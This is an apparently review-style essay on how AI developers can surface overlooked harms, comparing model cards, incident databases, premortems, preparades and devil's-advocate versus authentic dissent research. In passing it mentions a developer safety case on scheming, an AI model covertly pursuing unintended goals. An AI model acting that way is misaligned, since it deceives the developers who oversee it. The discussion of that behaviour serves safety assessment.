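# Eliciting harms that AI developers overlook through structured internal review and role-play exercises

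## What AI developers overlook and how an exercise tries to find it

People who build AI systems have to guess, before release, whom a system might hurt and how. Harm elicitation covers procedures meant to get them to name harms they would not have named unprompted. These procedures include checklists, impact assessments and exercises that assign participants a stance. A team may have to imagine that its product has failed, or that it has succeeded as fully as anyone hoped. One member may have to argue against a launch she favours. The exercises come from management research, ethics teaching and safety engineering, and similar ones now appear in the internal reviews of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

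Such exercises are worth the time only if developers miss harms and adopting a stance helps reveal some of those harms. The first condition is easier to check.

### Three lists of harm

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, covering risks named by developers, risks named by researchers, and harms reported in the news.

The developers' list comes from model cards, short documents that developers publish to describe a model's uses and limits. In July 2024 the team collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Only 64,116 of them had a section on risk, and about 85% of those sections had no useful content, mostly because the developer had not replaced the template's default text. The team used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to extract 37,401 mentions of a risk from the remaining 9,668 cards, and checked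 a sample by hand. After removing repeats, the team had 2,863 distinct risks.

For the researchers' list they took the MIT AI Risk Repository, which gathers 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. For harms that had happened they took the AI Incident Database, a public archive with volunteer editors, which in January 2025 held 869 incidents drawn from 4,406 media reports. All three lists then went into the same seven categories. Five of them show where the lists part:

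| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | over 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the risks developers mention fall into the other two categories. Discrimination and toxic content make up over 44% of their mentions (27% of incidents), and technical failures and limitations make up 37% (24% of incidents). Developers have good reason to worry about these categories, which cover about half of the recorded incidents. But they write much less in their cards about what other people might do with the model, even though fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents. For example, the card for one text-to-video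 model includes a warning that it "outputs realistic faces" but doesn't mention deepfake scams.

GPT-4o sorted the cards and the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested it on the repository, it put 32 of the 967 risks under malicious use where the human label put them elsewhere. Those errors make the gap between 17% and 22% doubtful, but they are far too few to explain the gap between 4% and 22%. The developers' percentages also count every repeat, and 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of one another, so the percentages partly reflect which boilerplate developers copy most. Also, the people who upload modified language models to Hugging Face are usually not the companies whose products end up in the news.

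*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) addresses that last problem by matching companies to their own incidents. Companies listed in the United States must disclose material risks to investors in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The team had filings from before and after 1,901 AI incidents, and in half of these cases the company did not disclose that type of risk in either period. Filings covered 67% of system failures but 2% of "social system harms", meaning damage to the information ecosystem, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power. Companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk for 42% of incidents of fraud, scams and manipulation.

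Companies write filings for investors, so omitting a harm is weak evidence that they were unaware of it. Their lawyers may only have thought it would cost the company nothing. The trend is better evidence. As companies named many more risks, the share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for social system harms it has stayed at 96% since the start of 2024.

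### Why incident records are an imperfect yardstick

The incident column is an incomplete standard for judging the other two, because harms can go unrecorded in incident databases. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the conditions a harm must meet to enter one. The harm has to be detectable, and someone has to recognise AI as the cause. A record has to exist, survive and reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its scope. A chatbot that produces something shocking in the United States easily meets these conditions, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may do more damage and never appear in the database.

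The AI Incident Database also gets most of its reports from a small group. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, warn that such data typically reflect how people report more than how often incidents occur. Incident databases are worst at capturing slow harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that they define an incident as a single event, which leaves little room for damage that builds up over years. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives growing dependency and subtle persuasion as examples. Even a complete count of incidents would depend on how many people use a system as well as on how dangerous it is.

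Newspapers readily cover deepfake fraud, so the 22% is not an estimate of how much AI harm is malicious. But the evidence that developers underrate misuse doesn't come from newspapers alone, because researchers, who work from theory as much as from news, give it 17%. The database is little help either way on socioeconomic harm, where the developers' shortfall shows mainly in comparison with the researchers' list. An exercise that is good at bringing out slow harms will therefore get almost no credit if it is judged by whether participants name harms that later appear in an incident database.

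### Why developers miss harms

Developers overlook harms partly because they know little about the people their systems affect. In 2020 NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, began asking authors to state the possible harmful effects of their work. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, read 35 of the resulting papers. They took the phrase "failure of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for visions of the future that fail to capture what is coming. Some authors counted only benefits to companies or governments as benefits, and thought of harm as mass disaster or as an obstacle to deployment. Others passed responsibility to whoever would use the method later, or held that theoretical work was exempt. The paper does not report how common each theme was. Boyarskaya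 and her colleagues are also sceptical of checklists, which tend to be too general for a particular system and may narrow what people look for.

Developers' tests have a similar gap. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) reports that 69% of real-world AI harms arise in the interaction between people and systems, but less than 10% of safety evaluations examine that interaction. The 69% is uncertain, since Allmendinger and colleagues used a different set of incidents and placed only about a quarter in this category. Still, the mismatch appears in medicine, where a language model can score almost perfectly on a benchmark but lose accuracy when ordinary users ask the questions. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of AI agents at IBM and found them alert to risks close to the product, such as wrong outputs and leaked data, but less alert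 to more distant effects, such as lost jobs.

Motivated reasoning can lead developers to overlook harms even when they know enough to spot them. It shows most clearly in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming (an AI model covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend) shows how the parts of such an argument fit together. A specific doubt that would undermine one of those parts if it held up is called a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer who writes a safety case for its own system is likely to reason towards a conclusion it already wants. For example, confirmation bias might lead it to test for a dangerous skill with tasks that are unlikely to bring the skill out. The paper proposes letting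 the developers argue for safety as hard as they can and appointing other people to attack the argument.

Some people see the harm but keep quiet. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that a review showing that a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly may help to establish negligence in court. Staff may also worry about breaching confidentiality agreements. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that 57–67% of the whistleblowers in its sample suffered retaliation, and that fear of it was a deterrent in over 40% of cases. The sample includes only people who spoke up, so it does not measure how many kept quiet.

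An exercise can plausibly help with each of these, but not equally. It can draw out what participants half know, but it cannot supply facts about users that nobody in the room has. It can temporarily redirect motivated reasoning toward looking for harms. An instruction to find fault also makes it safer for someone to raise a fault they had already noticed, at least during the meeting.

### The stances, and two meanings of "sincere"

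An optimistic stance means reasoning as if the system works and succeeds as its makers hope, and a pessimistic stance means reasoning as if it has failed. The best-known pessimistic exercise is the premortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and lists the reasons. In its optimistic counterpart, the preparade, the team assumes that the plan has succeeded and lists the reasons.

Optimism and pessimism are assumptions about the world, which a participant can hold sincerely or be told to adopt. An engineer, for example, may argue optimistically because she is optimistic or because the facilitator told her to. Someone taking a sincere stance argues for a position she actually holds, while someone in an assigned role has to adopt a position or character regardless of what she believes. A devil's advocate has an assigned role, as a group member told to argue against the group's preferred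 option, whereas authentic dissent comes from someone who really disagrees.

Here, "sincere" describes someone who believes the argument they are making, though people also use the word for someone who plays a part in earnest. Barrett and colleagues compare the developer who argues for safety to a defence lawyer, whose job is to make the strongest case for the client, not to take an impartial view. A good defence lawyer works in earnest but may privately think the client guilty, in which case she is not sincere in this sense. An engineer with real doubts is sincere, but may voice them so half-heartedly that nobody notices. If earnest effort is enough to bring out overlooked harms, a manager can assign someone to argue for safety, but if belief is needed, the organisation has to find the people who already have doubts and make it safe for them to talk. The experiments on dissent bear directly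 on which is needed.

### One product, six questions

A hypothetical team is a month from launching an assistant that drafts hospital discharge letters. The assistant reads the patient's record and writes a letter for the patient and their family doctor. A hospital doctor checks the draft and signs it.

| Stance | Question to the team |
|---|---|
| None | What harms could the assistant cause? |
| Pessimistic | It is a year after launch, and the hospital has switched the assistant off because it hurt patients. What went wrong? |
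| Optimistic | It is three years after launch, the drafts are excellent and every ward relies on them. How did that come about, and who is worse off? |
| Sincere | Do you yourself believe that the assistant is safe enough to launch next month? Argue for your answer. |
| Assigned role: devil's advocate | Whatever you think, make the case against launching. |
| Assigned role: a character | Your father is 82 and came home last night with this letter. What do you do with it? |

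The pessimistic question would probably bring out bad drafts, such as a letter that leaves out a changed dose of blood thinner or mixes up two patients' records. The optimistic question could bring out harms that occur because the product works well, such as doctors no longer reading drafts that are nearly always right, or trainees never learning to summarise a hospital stay. But in a plain preparade, teams explain only why the plan succeeded, so an experiment would have to separate the effect of adding "who is worse off" from that of the optimism. The question about the father draws attention to someone who neither built the assistant nor uses it, the sort of stakeholder whom Boyarskaya and colleagues found authors neglecting. These are guesses about what each question would bring out, and teams may answer differently.

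### What counts as an improvement

Suppose the team tries two of these questions on two groups. There are at least five things to compare:

- the number of harms each group lists
- harm coverage, meaning how many distinct kinds of harm are on the list
- severity, meaning how bad the listed harms would be, preferably in the eyes of judges who do not know which group wrote what
- confidence, meaning how sure the group is afterwards that the product is safe enough
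- changes that the team then makes to the product

A list of harms can improve on one measure without improving on the others. The model cards, for example, contain 37,401 mentions of risks but only 2,863 distinct risks. A group that lists twelve ways the letter could get a dose wrong has a long list that covers one kind of harm. A group can also widen its coverage by adding trivial items, such as an ugly font, and still miss the one harm that could kill somebody.

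Neither a rise nor a fall in a team's confidence is good in itself. Confidence can rise with good reason after a team finds and fixes ten harms, but it can also rise after an afternoon spent imagining success, with nothing fixed. Barrett and colleagues examined part of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95). A new doubt about one component should therefore noticeably lower confidence in the whole. If a group names several serious harms and feels as sure as before, either its list or its confidence is wrong.

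Patients would notice only changes to the product, which depend on more than the list of harms. Lee and colleagues distinguish awareness of a harm from the motivation and ability to act on it. In their interviews, 22 of the 35 developers said that mitigation raised engineering costs, and 15 described limited ownership of risks that arose in other teams' components or outside what they saw as their job. One developer already knew that an agent might exploit its users' trust, but had put off dealing with the risk because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now". Evaluations of harm-anticipation tools seldom check whether products change. According to a review that De Miguel Velazquez cites, they often test whether a tool is usable but not whether it achieves its purpose.

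## Imagining failure or success: experiments on the premortem

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, brought the premortem to a wide audience with a two-page magazine article for managers. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, argues that projects often fail because people who had doubts at the planning stage kept quiet about them. His remedy has four steps:

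1. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason for the failure, especially reasons that would normally be impolitic to mention.
3. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, and they go round until the lists run out.
4. After the session, the project manager goes through the reasons looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

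In a premortem the leader asks what did go wrong, rather than what might go wrong as in an ordinary critique, so nobody has to argue that failure is likely before describing it. Klein's best example concerns software for military planners of air campaigns. A team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting used the premortem to point out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention. Klein also claims that the exercise loosens people's attachment to a plan they have overinvested in, makes them feel valued for spotting weaknesses, and helps them notice early signs of trouble once the project is under way.

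He uses an exercise to show students why they need the premortem. At a class in 2022, he gave the audience time to read the workshop's agenda and then invited questions. Nobody spoke, although McDermott (2023), who was there, had noticed oddities in the order of events. In the version McDermott recommends, participants also spend two minutes at the end writing down what they themselves could do to make a fiasco less likely.

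In a premortem, everyone has to assume that the plan has failed, but each person gives reasons they find believable. A devil's advocate, by contrast, may have to defend an objection they do not share.

The preparade follows the same steps as the premortem but assumes success, and some managers combine the two. A passage from Bob Sutton's book *Scaling Up Excellence*, reproduced on the website Farnam Street, describes a version in which half the team imagines a complete disaster and the other half imagines a huge success. The team then uses the reasons from both halves to improve the plan.

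Most of the experiments measure how much such exercises lower people's confidence in a plan. Eliciting harms depends on whether people find more or better reasons for concern, but writers on the premortem sometimes treat lower confidence as if it showed that people had found them.

### Where the "30%" comes from

Klein's article cites a single piece of research, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Collins's review *The premortem*, which calls the academic literature on the method "thin", people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

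In Klein's article this became a 30% increase in "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". The result, as Collins describes it, does not support the word "correctly". Some later writers exaggerated the finding further. CUNY's *Perform a Project “Premortem” to Fix Problems Before They Happen*, a textbook chapter, attributes the 30% increase to imagining what *could* go wrong, which is close to the condition that produced fewer reasons. The Uncertainty Project, a site for practitioners, describes the 30% as an improvement in how accurately people forecast risks. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), however, who recommended premortems to policymakers in a paper for the Atlantic Council, claimed only that people generally find it easier to develop plausible reasons for an event once they imagine that it has happened.

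The original finding is about certainty, and a team can imagine certain success as easily as certain failure. If the effect carries over to plans, it supports the preparade as much as the premortem, at least as a way of getting people to write more, although in a preparade they would be writing more reasons for success.

### Lower confidence

Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins ran the first controlled test of the premortem itself in 2010. They gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic and had them evaluate it under five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list.

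The students who listed only cons are the most useful comparison because they were also looking for faults. Looking for faults therefore cannot explain the whole drop in confidence, and Veinott and her colleagues attribute the rest to the assumption that failure has already happened. When the students then thought of solutions, their confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group. That rise would be justified if the solutions were good, but it also means that a team's confidence depends heavily on whether someone asks before or after the team discusses fixes.

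Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott later compared imagined failure with imagined success in the poster *Premortem*. They gave 53 students a scenario in which their university warns of a possible security breach and gives them five days to change their email password. The students reviewed a plan and rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that it would succeed. One group then explained why it had failed completely, a second explained why it had succeeded completely (a "promortem" in the poster), and a third did an unrelated task. All three groups then rated the plan again.

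Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two groups (p = 0.024), and the effect was large by the usual convention (d = 0.81). With about 18 students per group, the true effect could easily be half that size. Imagining success made no detectable difference compared with the unrelated task. In a further experiment with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in a group made no difference to confidence, though a sample that small could miss a sizeable effect.

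Keysor and colleagues conclude from these results that a small change in procedure "led to better idea generation", but they report only confidence and self-rated understanding of the plan. They leave the analysis of reasons and solutions to future studies.

### Premortem against preparade

The largest comparison of imagined failure with imagined success comes from Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022), in *Problems with Premortems*. They ran three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in all:

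| What participants predicted or aimed for | Paid for the outcome | Recruited through | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of the NBA basketball playoffs | Yes | MTurk | 937 |
| Fantasy football results | Yes | Prolific | 708 |
| Reaching a personal health goal | No | Prolific | 615 |
| Solving anagrams (pilot) | Yes | Prolific | 85 |

MTurk and Prolific are websites where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant began by making a prediction or setting a goal. In the premortem condition they then imagined a bad outcome and gave at least two reasons for it, and in the preparade condition they did the same for a good outcome. In a third condition, the "preflection", they imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad. The control condition skipped this step. Each study used three of these four conditions. Participants then had a chance to improve their results,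 for example by doing research or changing a prediction, and reported how well they expected to do. In the anagram pilot, they reported their expectations before this chance.

The team looked at three outcomes. People who did the premortem were less confident, most clearly when compared with those who did the preparade. They were also more likely to attribute the imagined result to things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, while people who imagined success gave more credit to things they controlled, such as skill and effort. This difference was also clearest between the premortem and the preparade. The third outcome, taking action to improve the result, did not differ between conditions.

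Gandhi and colleagues call the pattern of blame a self-serving bias and warn that a tool designed to fix one bias can make another worse. The comparison with the preparade makes this convincing. Luck decides many playoff games, so someone who blames an injury for a failed prediction may be right, but luck should then feature just as much in explanations of success. The pattern could also arise without a self-serving bias, because people usually predict the result they consider most likely, so only a failed prediction needs a surprise to explain it. This explanation fits basketball better than health goals, where people's own effort matters more.

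Gandhi and colleagues have an entry on this work in the Academy of Management's 2022 proceedings, and Gandhi (2023) lists the project in her CV under a new title, "Debiasing and the Law of Unintended Consequences", with a final field experiment in progress. No full paper seems to have followed, so the most direct evidence comparing optimism with pessimism is still a research poster.

Its design also leaves out permission to speak, which Klein thought important. Participants worked alone, online, on their own predictions, with no boss to contradict and no colleagues to embarrass, so the studies test the effect of imagining failure. The premortem could do much more for an engineer who has known for weeks that the laptops are too slow than for someone predicting basketball scores, because it would give her a moment when saying so is normal.

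### Why confidence is a poor guide to the reasons

If a premortem group ends up less confident than a preparade group, it may have found more problems, but the same gap could appear even if neither group learned anything new. People who explain an outcome tend to find it more likely afterwards, whichever outcome it was. A student who spends five minutes explaining why a plan failed may therefore trust it less, even if she already knew every reason on her list, while a student who explains why it succeeded may trust it more.

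Listing more reasons for failure can leave people more confident. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) asked people to list either three or twelve thoughts about success or failure, and found that their judgements depended on how easily the thoughts came to mind as well as on their content. Three reasons for failure come easily and make failure seem likely, whereas people who struggle to think of twelve may conclude that the plan is fairly sound. A facilitator who presses a team to list every possible harm could therefore uncover more harms but lower the team's confidence less.

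Experimenters can at least check whether a group was overconfident at the start. In one question in Gandhi's studies, participants predicted which quarter of the group they would finish in, from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). If everyone judged their own place correctly, the average answer would be 2.5, so an average well above that shows overconfidence in the group as a whole. A team about to launch a product has no such benchmark, so nobody can tell whether a drop in its confidence from 90% to 70% made its estimate more accurate.

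### More reasons, or different ones

The best evidence that a premortem improves the search for risks comes from an experiment in Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which compared the premortem with brainstorming. In the set-up Collins describes, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team learned one of the two techniques and then had 45 minutes to identify the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique had produced them. A risk counted as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

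Premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed better changes to the plan. Because the scenario came from a real case, the panel could also check the lists against "black swans", serious and hard-to-predict problems that the original planners had missed. The premortem teams found more of those too. These results are far closer to harm elicitation than any measure of confidence, because independent judges scored the risks and some of the risks had occurred. However, team members influence one another, so the effective sample is between 17 and 25 teams, and nobody in the experiment imagined success. Gallop also reports that premortem teams did better on three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that they did not do better on all of them.

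Brainstorming is a fairly weak comparison for the premortem because its participants have no particular reason to be pessimistic. Veinott's group at Michigan Technological University chose a stronger one, the worst-case method, in which people think about the worst that could happen to a plan. In one experiment, 72 people used one of the two methods on their own group's plan for an engineering task. The methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, but the reasons fell into different categories. In a later experiment, 82 people were given a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons, again with a different mix.

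The change in mix matters for harm coverage because two pessimistic prompts can yield lists of equal length that cover different problems. A team might therefore gain more by using both prompts than by spending twice as long on one. A count by category cannot establish whether the premortem's mix is better.

The same group also studied what people do after a premortem. In one experiment, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, half with a premortem and half with the army's standard way of checking a plan. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls, showed less fixation (roughly, sticking with an approach that isn't working), and took no longer to plan or carry out the exercise. This is one of the few results in which a premortem improved performance.

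The benefit is less obvious over a longer project. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams that were building video games over a year. Teams came up with an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Excessive complexity, such as too many levels, was among the main reasons, yet few teams scaled their designs back. The cadets could apply what they had just said within minutes and without giving anything up, while the game developers would have had to drop features they wanted. AI developers who find a harm shortly before a launch are in the same position as the game developers.

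Reports from practitioners are more favourable than the experimental results. A task team at EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and strongly endorsed the technique. But organisations that keep using a method for that long probably already like it.

### From failed plans to harmed outsiders

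Whether a project fails is a separate question from whether it hurts people. The full premortem results published in *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, 2022) show the difference. The team was designing a scheme for rural libraries to lend tablets that connect people with little or no computer experience to a human tutor by video. Six team members ran two premortems in about an hour and a half. They listed 30 reasons for failure and 33 solutions, 15 of which were new to everyone on the team.

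That is a productive afternoon by the usual standard, but almost all 30 failures are ways for the service to break down, such as the tablet having no signal, no tutor logging on, someone losing the charger or the library closing. A microphone left on by accident is about the only one that directly threatens the borrower. When the team considered bad faith, it pictured borrowers who damage a tablet and hide it. One of the solutions is to wipe personal information from returned tablets, yet neither list of failures includes a borrower's details reaching the next user. Neither includes a newcomer who learns to go online, as intended, and then loses her savings to a scam.

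Bettin and colleagues set out to find risks to their project, and their results show that an AI team running a standard premortem is likely to find the same kind of risk. When the leader says that the system has failed, people explain how it stopped working or why nobody used it. The leader could instead say that the system has injured people, but the experiments above only tested explanations for failed plans and predictions. The closest case was the epidemic plan, whose failure would have harmed the public.

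A team planning its own project also tends to have the relevant knowledge, as with the slow laptops, and a playoff prediction turns out right or wrong within weeks. A team considering harms that develop slowly and affect outsiders often has neither the relevant knowledge nor quick feedback.

Gandhi's finding about blame could also mean something different for AI harms. Blaming the weather distracts someone with a health goal from what she can change, but other people's behaviour is a large part of what AI developers overlook, as Rao and colleagues found in the model cards. A premortem that turns developers' attention outward might therefore help them anticipate scammers, careless users and overworked doctors who sign drafts unread. It might also give them an excuse, since a team that blames the doctors will probably suggest more training for doctors rather than fix an interface that makes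 it easy to sign without reading.

Experiments have adequately tested whether the preparade changes confidence, but have hardly tested whether it helps find harms, because participants only had to explain success. Their explanations could still be useful. If a team says its assistant succeeded because doctors kept checking every draft, it has named a condition that safety depends on, and someone can then ask what would happen if the doctors stopped checking.

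## Sincere dissent and the assigned devil's advocate

In a premortem everyone looks for faults, but many organisations give that job to one person. The Catholic Church created an office for it in 1587. When the Church considered a candidate for sainthood, the devil's advocate argued against canonisation, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church abolished the traditional position in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, itVinvited Christopher Hitchens, a sincere critic who had already called her a fraud, to make the case against her instead of assigning an official to do so.

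Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*. She suspects that Hitchens made the Church examine the evidence more carefully, even though it decided his argument was irrelevant. In preferring real critics, she draws on two experiments that she and her colleagues published in 2001, which compared authentic dissent with devil's advocacy.

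### The same words from different speakers

In one experiment, Nemeth's team put participants in groups of four, separated by partitions and able to communicate only by computer. Each group discussed how much to award for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing among eight bands from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". Everybody favoured less than $150,000, as Nemeth expected from a pretest. Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three members, but the researchers had written them in advance. Two members always agreed with the participant. The third either also agreed, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

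Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced authentic dissent listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position. Nemeth concludes that the technique appears to do the reverse of what its users want. But the comparison she describes is with authentic dissent. A devil's advocate could do worse than a real dissenter and still leave people more balanced than if nobody had objected.

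Perhaps the advocate failed because listeners didn't know what she really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this by varying what the group knew about her:

| Speaker | Asked to play devil's advocate? | What the group knew about her own view |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic dissenter | No | She believed what she argued |
| Advocate, view unknown | Yes | Nothing |
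| Advocate, view opposed to the role | Yes | She agreed with the majority |
| Advocate, view in line with the role | Yes | She believed what she argued |

In each condition, groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the researchers typed the same prewritten comments. The participants then listed as many solutions as they could, and the researchers scored the lists for quantity and quality.

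Authentic dissent led to more solutions than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate, and to more creative ones on a measure that combined quantity and quality. The three kinds of advocate did not differ from one another on any measure. Nemeth gives no sample sizes in her account, and if there were few groups, the experiment could have missed modest differences between the advocates.

Almost everyone had expected the advocate who believed her assigned view to do as well as the authentic dissenter. She held the same belief, the group knew it, and she typed the same words. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked her to play the part. Neither her belief nor a good script was enough to stimulate the listeners once she had an official role. A manager who learns that an engineer doubts a product and makes her the official critic may therefore weaken the effect of her doubts on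 her colleagues. AI companies that appoint internal reviewers run the same risk, although a single laboratory experiment is weak evidence for a rule about how to staff a review.

### Discounting and bolstering

Nemeth offers several reasons why people discount an assigned argument. They can't tell how the speaker's words relate to her beliefs, they see no conviction or courage in a performance, and they can't hope to change the mind of someone who is playing a part. The first reason doesn't apply to the advocate who was publicly known to agree with the position she was assigned, but the others might.

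Some discounting would also be reasonable. If three colleagues want to launch a product and a fourth objects unprompted, she probably thinks something is wrong and serious enough to risk an argument. If the manager asked her to object, she would have done so whether or not the product was dangerous. Her colleagues can still judge each point on its merits, but they learn very little from the fact that she objected.

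The other proposed mechanism is bolstering, in which people respond to a challenge by rehearsing reasons for the view they already hold. *An Experimental Examination of Strategies for Resisting Persuasion* (Cameron, Jacks and O'Brien, 2002) distinguishes it from counterarguing, in which people try to rebut the challenge. Suppose a devil's advocate warns that the discharge-letter assistant might leave out a changed dose. A colleague who counterargues may say that the pharmacy checks every dose, which somebody can verify. A colleague who bolsters may say that the assistant saves doctors an hour a night, which may be true but doesn't answer the warning.

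Nemeth and colleagues interpret the injury case as bolstering. Bolstering would be a serious problem for harm elicitation, because a team could finish a session with a devil's advocate believing it had considered the other side when it had mostly reminded itself why it liked the product. The thought lists are consistent with that interpretation, but they don't show whether an assigned critic makes people more one-sided than no critic at all.

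### Groups that really disagree

Nemeth's dissenters followed scripts, but Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied people who actually disagreed. They recruited 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations, asked each which option they favoured, and formed groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, while in others one member disagreed. The researchers also varied whether the group used a devil's advocate.

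Schulz-Hardt and colleagues then looked at bias in the search for information, meaning a tendency to seek material that supports the option the group already prefers. Real disagreement prevented this bias better than devil's advocacy did. They identify confidence as an important mediator, so dissent seems to have worked partly by changing how sure the groups were. A colleague who remains unconvinced gives the group a reason for doubt that one playing a part does not. Experiments on the premortem mostly measured only the drop in confidence, whereas this one linked confidence to what people did next.

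A dissenter can be useful even when wrong. In a later experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, groups with dissent made better decisions, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensively. They did better still if one of the dissenters favoured the correct solution. An engineer on a review team who worries about the wrong harm might therefore get her colleagues to look closely enough to find a different one.

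Real disagreement and an assigned critic can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several rounds. Escalation of commitment, which means persisting with a losing course of action or investing more in it, fell in groups that used a devil's advocate and whose members had disagreed beforehand. The devil's advocate may have helped by giving an existing disagreement a place in the discussion. If so, a company can both assign a critic and look for people with doubts, but only assigning a critic is a poor substitute for finding those people.

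Reviews of this research tend to distinguish more sharply between sincere and assigned dissent. Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues (2021) write in *Group-level integrative complexity* that dissent generally helps only when it is sincere, because people don't take faked dissent seriously. They cite Nemeth's two experiments for this, so their statement adds no independent evidence. They also cite Greitemeyer's study as an example of the benefits of dissent, although the groups that escalated less also had an assigned advocate.

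Their own experiment is more informative about how a group can use dissent once it has it. Groups of four students, with twelve groups in each condition, wrote joint statements on a contested social question. The researchers scored each statement for integrative complexity, which is low if the writers accept only one view, higher if they recognise several, and highest if they also work out how the views relate. Groups whose members disagreed recognised more views. Groups scored highest when their members disagreed and joined the discussion one at a time, with the group summing up where it stood before each new member arrived. For a team reviewing a product, recognising several views resembles harm coverage. Relating the views also matters, for example when a fix for one harm makes another worse.

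### What arguing does to the person who argues

All these experiments measured how dissent affects a group, but an assigned role also affects the person who plays it. This matters when a company tells its developers to argue that a product is safe. The classic experiment on this effect is in Greenwald's *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (1969).

Greenwald asked 50 students at Ohio State University whether undergraduate education should be general or specialised. He then told each of them, regardless of their answer, which side they would have to defend in short essays. They first judged whether ten arguments, five for each side, were valid. Accepting an argument for specialised education or rejecting one for general education scored +1, and the reverse scored −1, so total scores could range from −10 to +10. The students never wrote the essays. Another 48 students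 judged the same arguments without expecting to write.

| What students expected to argue | Average score of those who favoured specialised education | Average score of those who favoured general education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own view | 4.08 | −3.87 | 7.95 |
| Nothing | 2.00 | −3.44 | 5.44 |
| The opposite view | 1.70 | 0.00 | 1.70 |

The gap would have been zero if students had judged the arguments without regard to their own opinion. Among those who expected to argue the opposite view, it was too small to distinguish from zero. The assignment made them judge that side's arguments more favourably, but only by about enough to cancel their original bias. Final opinions also shifted towards the assigned side. A preliminary experiment with 66 students produced a similar pattern.

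Students who expected to defend their own view were the most biased. The increase over students with no essay to write could be chance (p = 0.09, one-tailed), and Greenwald treats it as only suggestive. He also ran that comparison group after the main experiment and did not assign students to it at random. It is much clearer that expecting to defend their own view did not make students fairer.

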